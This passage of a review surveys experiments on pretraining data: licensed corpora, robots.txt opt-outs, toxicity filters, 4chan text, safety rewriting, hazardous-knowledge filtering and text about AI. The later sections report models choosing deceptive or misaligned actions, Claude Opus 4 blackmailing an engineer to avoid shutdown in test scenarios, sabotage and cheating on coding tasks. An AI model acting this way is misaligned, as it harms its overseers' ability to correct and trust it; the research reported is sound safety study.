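The results in Common Corpus also support a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that its models are comparable to others of similar size. Its 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 79.7% on a multilingual grammar test, almost the same as the 79.9% of Google's Gemma 3 1B. But on a test of choosing the right ending for a story, it scored 52.6% against Gemma's 59.4%, and guessing would give 50%.

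Later projects are more encouraging. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on about 170 billion tokens from the Common Pile. It outperformed the other open models of similar size that were tested. *MixtureVitae* (2025) combines openly licensed text with model-written text and many worked examples in mathematics and reasoning. On mathematics and code, a model trained on it matched or beat SmolLM2, which used far more computing power and was trained on data that included unlicensed text. The Common Pile's builders avoid model-written text because nobody has established whether a model trained on unlicensed work can produce openly licensed output. If it can't, a corpus containing such output may benefit indirectly from text its builders had no permission to use.

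Two projects applied licence rules after pretraining. *Multi-SFT* (2026) describes half a million openly licensed instructions and responses in five European languages. Models trained on them did better in the four non-English languages than models trained on the original English sources, and no worse in English. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), limiting the training articles to openly licensed ones lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. The restriction also cut the number of articles from 2,657 to 1,431, so some or all of the loss may come from having less text.

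### Leaving out sites that have opted out

Fan and colleagues tested the weaker rule with matched models. They started from FineWeb-Edu and removed every page whose site, as of January 2025, blocked at least one crawler on a list that included those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl. This removed 8% of the tokens. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the full corpus and the other on the reduced corpus. Both trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment measures the effect of losing particular sites, not of having less text.

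The guessing rates in the table follow from the number of answers each test offers.

| Test | Guessing | All sites | Without opted-out sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 34.1 | 32.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25 | 70.0 | 69.1 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
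| PIQA (practical tasks) | 50 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 33 | 40.4 | 41.5 |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 25 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | about 0 | 34.7 | 35.4 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 |
| Average | | 42.5 | 42.8 |

The model trained without the opted-out sites scored slightly higher, but only because of Winogrande. Without that test, it would be behind by 0.3 points (41.1 against 41.4). The difference is tiny either way, and Fan and colleagues reasonably conclude that obeying the opt-outs caused almost no loss of general knowledge. The result is less convincing because both models scored close to chance on several tests, and models that are guessing will score about the same whatever they were trained on.

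Specialist results were more mixed. On a separate set of factual questions, the model trained without opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists and on false statements written to fool language models.

To study particular subjects, Fan and colleagues briefly continued training models that had seen only permitted text, with or without some of the opted-out sites. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, adding back medical sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central raised scores from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical research and from 44.5% to 46.9% on public health and science facts. Adding sites on unrelated subjects moved some scores by about a point, so the medical gap is probably real but not large. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, the medical sites didn't help with the biomedical questions.

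A builder could perhaps recover part of this loss legitimately. BioMed Central publishes its articles under open licences, and the Common Pile gets openly licensed medical papers from PubMed Central, a public archive. BioMed Central's crawler rules matter less if builders can get its articles from the archive instead of crawling its site.

Adding back news or science sites made no clear difference, but the experiment had a much better chance of detecting an effect for medicine. The opted-out medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion from the news sites and 1.4 billion from the mathematics and science sites.

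### Apertus

Apertus, a Swiss family of models, applies the same rule on a much larger scale. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the developers collected robots.txt files in January 2025 from the sites with the most text, covering up to a million English domains and a million non-English ones. If a site's file blocked AI crawlers, they deleted its pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. They then trained the first models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens.

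This is better than obeying only the file in force on the day of the crawl, which doesn't help a writer who learned about AI training later. But when the builders had no file for a site, they treated its text as usable. The gardener's blog is unlikely to be among the largest million sites, so they would probably never have read its refusal. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the exclusion rule removed about 2% of a collection of web pages with images. Keeping only sites in their robots.txt database would have removed about 96%.

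Xu and colleagues compared the base models with others of similar size. The scores are averages, in per cent.

| Tests | Apertus 1.0 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | 66.9 | 66.6 | 61.9 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| Factual knowledge | 43.8 | 43.5 | 42.6 | 42.1 | 60.1 |
| Reasoning, mathematics and code | 34.0 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 | 71.9 |
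| Multilingual tasks | 50.3 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 47.5 | 48.3 |

Most of Apertus 1.0's weakness in mathematics and code came from choices other than the opt-out rule. Version 1.5 kept the rule and gained 19 points, after its developers, among other changes, raised the share of mathematics and code in the text from 15% to 41% for the last main stage of pretraining. Qwen3.5 is still far ahead on knowledge and reasoning, but its developers haven't published its training text, so nobody outside can tell how much of that lead comes from sites that Apertus leaves out.

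### Larger models

Fan and colleagues warn that their models may have been too small to learn what the opted-out sites had to teach. They wrote 1,000 four-choice questions about New York Times articles, on which guessing would score 25%. The model trained on all sites scored 28.9% and the one trained without the opted-out sites scored 27.5%, a difference of 14 questions. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 89.8% without being shown the articles. A model that can learn that much from news could lose more knowledge when publishers opt out.

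Results from the larger Apertus models are inconclusive on this point. The 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 scored 47.3% on factual knowledge, against 51.5% for an OLMo 3 model less than half its size. The gap could mean that honoring opt-outs hurts performance more in larger models. It could equally come from training problems, since the developers suspect they adjusted the first 70B model too slowly during training, and they trained its successor on only half the planned tokens.

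A more basic limit is the supply of openly licensed text. Comma's developers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to train it on 2 trillion tokens. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that Common Corpus alone is enough only for small models. The opt-out rule leaves far more text, so Apertus could train on 15 trillion tokens.

### Recent news and culture

Fan and colleagues also trained a model without any pages from 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out. Its scores hardly changed, even on questions about politics and changing facts. They think the model learned the same facts from copies and from other sources. Their search for long passages matching the New York Times supports this. Removing opted-out sites reduced the share of documents with such a passage only from 0.354% to 0.267%, and many of the remaining matches were republished articles. Obeying opt-outs may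 therefore have little effect on scores partly because copies of the excluded pages remain in the data, and removing those copies too might lower scores more.

These tests barely measure knowledge of contemporary culture or events since the crawls ended. Open collections have especially little text on these subjects. In the United States, books published before 1929 are in the public domain, and the historical books and newspapers in Common Corpus are at least 80 years old. A model trained on them may write good Victorian prose but be unable to answer questions about a recent novel. Opt-outs also make the remaining news less reliable, since reputable sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do.

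### Whether an open licence amounts to consent

"The Common Pile v0.1" concedes that someone who chose an open licence may never have thought about language models, but argues that most such licences grant rights "in all media and formats whether now known or hereafter devised". This is a good argument that training is legally permitted, but a weaker one that people consented to it, since few foresaw this use. Many of these licences also require credit. A corpus can give credit by keeping authors' names, but nobody can yet reliably trace a model's answer to the people whose text shaped it.

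Selecting text by licence and selecting it by robots.txt give opposite results for Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. The Common Pile includes its contributors' answers because they carry an open licence, but Fan and colleagues removed its pages as text without permission because its robots.txt file blocks AI crawlers. The contributors who tried to delete their answers in protest had already granted the licence, and they don't control the robots.txt file.

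## Experiments on toxic, political and fictional text in the training mix

Leaving text out of a corpus can change how a model behaves as well as what it knows. The Pile retains some objectionable text, partly because its creators thought models might learn from it without adopting its views. Researchers test this belief by training models whose data differ only in one source or filter, then comparing how the models behave.

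Two choices in the design matter a great deal. Removing text also leaves less to train on, so some researchers repeat the remaining text to make up the total, and others keep the clean text constant and add objectionable text to it. They also have to decide when to test: right after pretraining, or after post-training and other adjustments. (Text about AI itself, the subject of *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), has its own section.)

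### Toxicity filters

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and the Pile. For some versions, they used the Perspective API, a classifier trained on forum comments, to remove documents it scored as toxic, meaning profane, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group. They tried five cut-offs on the classifier's scale from 0 to 1, as well as C4's original word list and an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents.

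To measure toxic output, the researchers had each model continue the same prompts 25 times. To measure how well the models recognised offensive text, they fine-tuned each one on labelled examples and tested it on new ones. The table shows changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Version of C4 | Text kept | Harmless prompts that led to toxic text | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
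|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the least toxic documents | 92% | 49.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Unfiltered | 100% | 41.8% | | |
| Without scores above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Without scores above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Without scores above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Without pages containing listed words | 79% | 31.8% | −1.8% | not given |

Stricter filters made the models less toxic but worse at spotting toxicity. With the strictest filter, the score on a test of deliberately tricky hate speech fell from 84.2 to 75.6. That model still produced something toxic for a fifth of the harmless prompts, although the filter had discarded almost two-fifths of the training text. The lower scores on question answering are weaker evidence against filtering, because they may be due to training on less text.

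The word list reduced toxic output by about as much as the classifier's 0.7 cut-off but removed 21% of the text instead of 14%.

When Longpre and colleagues filtered low-quality pages out of C4, models trained on the remaining text did better on most tasks, but their toxic output rose by 7–11%. Well-edited prose can still be offensive. The Pile's books, for example, scored high on quality but had the most profane and sexual content of any part of the corpus.

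The researchers advised developers to prioritise recognising toxicity during pretraining, noting that others were already reducing toxic output afterwards. They had the resources to train each version only once, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

### Political text

Toxicity filters don't remove politely worded opinions. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether such text changes a model's political leaning. After using a classifier to remove hateful text, they continued pretraining two existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size: left-wing, centrist and right-wing news, and left-wing, right-wing and non-political Reddit posts.

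The researchers then gave the models the political compass test, a questionnaire with 62 statements that places people on a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa is built to fill in blanks, so it supplied the missing verb in "I ... with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 generated a reply, and another model classified whether the reply agreed with the statement.

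The models generally moved towards the politics of the text, but usually not far. The largest reported shift came from left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64. Training for longer and on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

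The shifts also affected hate speech detection. Feng and colleagues trained one version of RoBERTa on left-wing news and another on right-wing Reddit posts, then trained both to detect hate speech. The left-wing version scored higher on hate speech against Black people (89.9 versus 88.0), while the right-wing version scored higher on hate speech against white people (86.9 versus 86.2). The gaps are small, but both versions had the same starting model and the same hate speech examples, so the political text is the likely cause.

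The questionnaire results are harder to interpret. Critics of the political compass complain of vague statements and unclear scoring, and two numbers can't describe a person's politics very well, let alone a model's. When a model fills a blank with "agree", the answer shows only which word its training made more probable. The model might answer differently if the prompt described another speaker. Because the political text came after ordinary pretraining, the experiment can't show what the same text would do if mixed into a corpus from the start.

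### Labelling text instead of removing it

Ordinary pretraining gives a model no sign of which text is objectionable, but developers can add one. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used a classifier to score every sentence in a sample of the Pile for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They call this conditional training, because the model learns what text is probable given the marker:

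ordinary pretraining: P(sentence | earlier text)

conditional training: P(sentence | earlier text, marker)

When people use the model, the software supplies the "good" marker. The model still learned from the toxic sentences, but learned to predict them after the other marker.

The models were very small even for 2023, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of training text. Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of their output to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining. Filtering out toxic documents also worked well, but the filtered model was worse than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, while the conditional model was slightly better.

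Adding the markers late was less effective. When Korbak and colleagues applied the same method to personal information, the conditional model wrote 0.0013 personal details per character, while a model that had the markers only in the second half of its training wrote 0.0018. Neither approach was secure. When another language model wrote prompts designed to provoke bad output, every model's scores kept getting worse over ten rounds.

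This is good early evidence for part of the Pile builders' belief. A model can use objectionable text without reproducing it by default, provided someone has marked it as objectionable.

### Adding 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the belief with unlabelled text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus enough 4chan posts to make up 0% to 25% of the total. They trained each version twice from different random starting points.

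They expected toxic text to make toxicity easier to remove, because of how models store concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space of many dimensions. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The researchers measure a concept's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

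Each v is a direction of length 1, so the result is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature was more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of it reduced its entanglement. If the same holds for toxicity, it will be more entangled with other concepts in a model that has seen little toxic text, and suppressing it will do more unintended damage.

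They compared several ways of suppressing toxicity. One was to instruct the model to write respectful text. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes. Fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts.

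| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

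Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone, but it was less toxic after every kind of correction tested. The benefit from steering peaked when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data and shrank at higher shares.

The strong-steering scores look best, but strong steering also made both models worse at predicting ordinary web text. The 4chan model's prediction error rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's rose less, from 2.60 to 2.88. The results for weak steering and preference training are more convincing because the two models' errors were almost the same under those methods.

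The experiment also lacks an important control. Li and colleagues did not train a model on C4 plus the same amount of polite forum conversation, so some of the benefit could come from informal dialogue, or just from extra text. They do have some evidence that toxicity itself mattered. Simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the 4chan model's internal activity than from the clean model's, a real but small difference of about one percentage point on average.

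### Rewriting harmful pages

Developers can also keep a harmful page's subject and change its wording. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of them. They had a language model rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3. In one example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into short moral lessons.

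All the models then had ordinary safety training. After that, they had a little training on school mathematics, because even harmless extra training can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows how often each model still complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
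| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

The researchers attribute the rise in the second row to the model never having seen harmful material, which meant it could not learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but the safest pages are also a narrower selection of text, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The later improvements come from text that the researchers wrote for the purpose, some of it in much the same form as the test, so they don't show that the original pages were useful in their original wording.

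Maini and colleagues also put a warning marker inside unsafe passages during pretraining. As the finished model generated text, software discarded the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that marker. This cut the success rate to about 8%. When they added the marker only in later training, the rate was about 30%, which fits the earlier finding that labels work better when used from the start of training.

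Rewriting doesn't settle the question of consent, because the developer still needs the writer's page to make the new text.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering training data could stop a model from learning facts related to biological weapons, whereas the experiments above tested what a model tends to say. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on such subjects.

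Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. In the weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones. "Pathogen" is one of the listed terms, so the stricter version could have removed the gardener's post about potato blight.

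The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text meant to restore the knowledge, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or retrieved with a search tool, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other defences. Their results show that the models lacked certain facts, not that they had become more likely to refuse harmful requests.

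### How misaligned examples affect later training

Pretraining text might also have effects that appear only after further training. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pretraining text affects how far the misbehaviour spreads.

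They used a small model and an artificial language to control everything the model learned. Each task had two acceptable answers, such as the last or first item in a sequence. They called one answer aligned and the other misaligned, and varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. After pretraining, they trained the model to give aligned answers everywhere, then retrained it to give misaligned ones in a single domain.

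On the hardest task, the rate of misaligned answers in other domains rose from about 7% to 15% as their share in pretraining grew. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. On the hardest task, the rate in other domains also rose from 20% to 37% of the rate in the retrained domain, so stronger retraining doesn't fully explain the increase.

This suggests that later training can leave traces of pretraining that a test of the corrected model would miss. But it provides little evidence about toxic web pages, because the "misaligned" answers were harmless symbols, and Askin and colleagues did not report a model with none of them in pretraining. A corpus in which a third of the examples are bad is also already far worse than an ordinary web crawl.

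### Why the results seem to conflict

The arguments for filtering out toxic text and for including it rest largely on tests at different stages. In the experiments on toxicity filters and on 4chan data, training on more toxic text made the base model more toxic. Including 4chan data showed an advantage only after the model was corrected with steering, so someone who downloads such a model and doesn't apply the steering gets the more toxic version.

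Harmful compliance, which rose after training on only the safest pages, differs from offensive output because a model can politely help someone commit fraud. Longpre and colleagues counted offensive continuations of a prompt, while Maini and colleagues counted harmful requests that a model fulfilled after two further rounds of training.

A model can put together an insult from ordinary words, but it can't easily work out the result of a laboratory experiment that is missing from its training data. Filtering therefore makes most sense for specific dangerous facts, particularly when the developer plans to release the weights. A developer who controls the finished model has some reason to keep a limited amount of offensive language in the training data and label it.

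The belief that models can learn from objectionable text without adopting its views is partly right. They can learn to recognise and avoid such text, but ordinary pretraining also teaches them to imitate it. In these experiments, the models stopped imitating it only when researchers added labels, further training or steering. Most of the tests measured rude language or compliance, which are poor indicators of a model's views.

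### Fiction, emails and forum threads

None of these experiments isolates fan fiction, private emails or ordinary forum threads. Longpre and colleagues came closest in another part of their work, where they divided the Pile into nine groups of sources and trained a model without each group in turn. They compared each model with one trained on the whole Pile.

| Group left out | Share of text | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
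|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl pages | 26.9% | −2.1% | −1.9% | −4.8% |
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2% | −1.3% | −2.7% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | −5.2% | −1.5% | −1.4% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2% | −0.4% | −0.3% |
| Emails, chat logs, Hacker News, subtitles and European Parliament proceedings | 1.2% | +0.4% | +0.1% | +0.4% |

The last row shows the effect of leaving out six components of the Pile together. This made almost no difference, but the tests did not cover writing an email or holding a conversation, the tasks the Pile's builders included these sources for. The effects of removing different sources could also cancel out, for example if removing the Enron emails changed something that removing parliamentary speeches changed back.

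The books group combines Books3, which is not all fiction, with self-published books and old classics. A model trained without the group did 1.0% better on questions about stories and 6.5% worse on common sense. The second result doesn't show that novels teach common sense, because leaving out code and mathematics lowered the same score by 5.8%. All nine removals lowered it, so the model trained on the whole Pile may have done unusually well on those questions by chance.

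The 4chan study does isolate one forum, but an extreme one, and its results say little about a thread in which gardeners discuss blight.

The existing experiments don't support the claim that fan fiction is indispensable, or the claim that it causes a model's bad habits. A better test would be fairly simple: researchers could train one model with fan fiction and another with the same amount of other prose, then compare their stories and behaviour before and after post-training. Li and colleagues trained each of their models in less than 12 hours on 16 processors, so a university could run a small version.

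## Experiments on text about AI in the training mix

Web corpora include fiction, news articles, research papers and blog posts about artificial intelligence. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, suggested that such text could help cause the behaviour it describes. When a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model predicts what an AI assistant would do next. If the corpus describes many AIs that lie to avoid shutdown, lying becomes a more likely continuation.

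This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment. An AI is "misaligned" if it acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Text that isn't objectionable in itself, such as a careful paper on how to catch deceptive models, could have the same effect as a film plot about a murderous computer. Turner has called the idea "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

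### Adding and removing text about AI

For *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion were selected text for midtraining, a short late stage of pretraining.

One model was trained on the ordinary mix. For a second, the researchers removed text about AI and repeated other documents to make up the total. Two more were trained on the ordinary mix plus synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The AIs took the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's. The synthetic documents imitated research papers, news reports, lectures and science fiction.

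The filter was crude. It dropped every page that contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or a pair such as "robot" and "kills", which removed 9.3% of the pretraining text. One of the dropped pages was a news report about a university discussion of military ethics.

To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on essays, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own goals. The researchers asked each question in eight ways, swapping the options in half of them.

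They had written about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question that came from an article or podcast. They wrote none for the 1,503 questions from the textbook, so the results on those questions give a better idea of how far the effect spreads. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, in per cent. In the last column, the models had been post-trained and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

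| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 42 |
| Misaligned documents in a final extra stage | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |
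| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Aligned documents in a final extra stage | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Aligned documents had by far the largest effect, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. Misaligned documents spread throughout training raised the rate by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions.

The effect of ordinary web text is less certain than the drop from 45% to 31% suggests. A model that guesses or always picks the first option will choose the misaligned action half the time. The model trained on the ordinary mix was the most prone to choose by position, so part of its high score may come from that tendency rather than from behaviour learned from stories. Rates of 60% or more can't come from guessing, but the models that reached them had just trained on documents written to produce that result.

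### What survived post-training

All the models then received the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. After this, the model trained with aligned documents throughout chose the misaligned action in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Without an instruction to behave well, the rates were 13% and 35%.

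The result for misaligned documents fits the hypothesis poorly. The model trained on them throughout ended with a misbehaviour rate of 21%, well below the ordinary model's. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour is easier to correct, as in the 4chan experiment. But the models that got misaligned documents only near the end trained on about a tenth as many and finished at 42–43%, so more misaligned text led to about half as much misbehaviour, at least when it came early.

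Chance could explain some of this, because the researchers trained one model per condition. The models given these documents throughout training also came from separate pretraining runs, while the others shared a pretrained model with the ordinary one. The rate for the model given misaligned documents throughout fell sharply at the start of midtraining, although the share of such documents had not changed, and the researchers could not explain why.

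Further training on Python code and multiple-choice questions did not undo the gains from aligned documents, but training on bad advice did. The researchers fine-tuned four models on dangerous medical tips, reckless financial advice or risky sports recommendations, and all four began to misbehave on unrelated subjects. One model trained on aligned documents and then on the financial advice recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

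### How much the questions can show

Choosing between two written options is a weak test of what a model would do with real tools over several hours, but these models were too small for such tasks. The questions do measure something relevant. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action in under 1% of cases when told to be harmless and in 99% when told to imitate a misaligned AI, which shows that the options are easy to tell apart. This result does not establish that a model's choices predict its behavior.

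The synthetic documents also closely resembled the test. Even the textbook questions concern the same dangers, such as deception and power-seeking, in the same format. Tice and colleagues also tried material that resembled the test less, adding 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal artificial companion. This worked much less well. Perhaps too few of the words in a novel concern the AI's conduct, or perhaps models of this size can't apply a story's lesson about friendship to a decision about shutdown. The experiment provides little support for the idea that stories about kind AIs will make a model safe.

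OLMo 2 7B, trained without these documents, chose the misaligned action in 8% of cases under the same instruction. This suggests that developers can get equally low scores by other means, although the comparison is unfair to the smaller project because OLMo 2 7B had much more training of other kinds.

Average scores on seven standard tests of ability also fell by two to four points. The model with aligned documents throughout dropped from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on practical tasks. Each model was trained only once, so it is unclear how much of this is noise. A model costs about $35,000 to train, so other groups could afford to repeat the main comparison.

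### Two developers' own models

In March 2026, OpenAI tried the same synthetic documents on a larger pretrained model, the size of its small reasoning model o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one copy on 230,000 aligned documents, another on the same number of misaligned ones and a third on neither. OpenAI then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and factual questions, with no safety training.

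On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than in the original study. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents had similar results on five of seven chat tests. On another, about difficult trade-offs in fields such as health and law, the model trained on misaligned documents behaved better. On tasks where the models could act, such as coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, their averages did not differ significantly.

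In the chat tests, training on either kind of document gave results at least as good as training on neither. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment may make the subject more prominent in the model, however the AI in the document behaves. That would undercut the hypothesis that the AI's conduct in the text is what matters. The company also raises the possibility that such documents make a model better at noticing a test, which would improve its scores without improving its behaviour.

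Anthropic reports much better results from different text. It started with fictional scenarios in which models could blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to a gap in safety training, which then consisted mostly of conversations and did not cover models acting with tools. They think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

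Researchers tried to change Claude's default behaviour by training it on 14 million tokens of machine-written stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. Misbehaviour in the test scenarios fell significantly, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Training on a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that behaved better at the start of reinforcement learning continued to behave better than the others throughout it.

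The experiments don't establish the company's explanation for the blackmail. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company's researchers as attributing it to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". To test the stories, Kutasov and colleagues compared a model trained on them with one that wasn't, and they describe no model pretrained without text about evil AIs. The comparison also didn't include a model given the same number of stories about something else, or about AIs that behave badly. The control with badly behaved AIs is important because misaligned documents also helped in OpenAI's experiments.

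Conversations in which Claude advises a person facing an ethical dilemma were a more efficient remedy than good stories. Anthropic used 3 million tokens of them to reduce the misbehaviour rate to around 1%. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the public version of the report, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, but those models received several kinds of safety training.

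The two companies' findings conflict less than they appear to, because their experiments differed. OpenAI used short scenarios that other people had written for a particular set of questions, and gave the model no safety training afterward. Anthropic described its own model's character at length, then trained the model on conversations that expressed that character. Text about AI may have little effect on its own but more when later training reinforces it.

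### When later training disagrees

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested that directly with models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a seafaring world in which AI clerks assign trading runs to crews. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about clerks who minimise cost. All the models then received 8,192 worked examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fit either motive.

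When the researchers made the two motives conflict, the largest charter model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheaper crew over the fair one, the rate fell to 13%, even though the model had trained on 190 million tokens of documents and replayed web text beforehand. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so asking about its principles would not have revealed the change.

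The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. The later training included examples of five of the charter's seven clauses, and only the documents covered the other two. The largest model followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't seen the documents. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two clauses but gave no examples of them.

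Baines and colleagues ran most conditions once, in a simple game, and they expect that leading companies have better training recipes. Anthropic has published a more favourable result for 41 million tokens of documents about the rules a model should follow. Training on them before fine-tuning reduced misbehaviour more than fine-tuning alone, whether the fine-tuning used 1,250 examples or 80,000. The fine-tuning examples in that experiment supported the documents, but real post-training data comes from many sources, and a developer can't easily rule out that 2% of it rewards something else.

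Even unrelated training can gradually remove the effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied concern for animals because ordinary safety training barely addresses it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 3,000 synthetic documents, and it scored 77% on a 26-question test of compassionate reasoning. A model trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. However, the first model was trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that documents work better than questions and answers.

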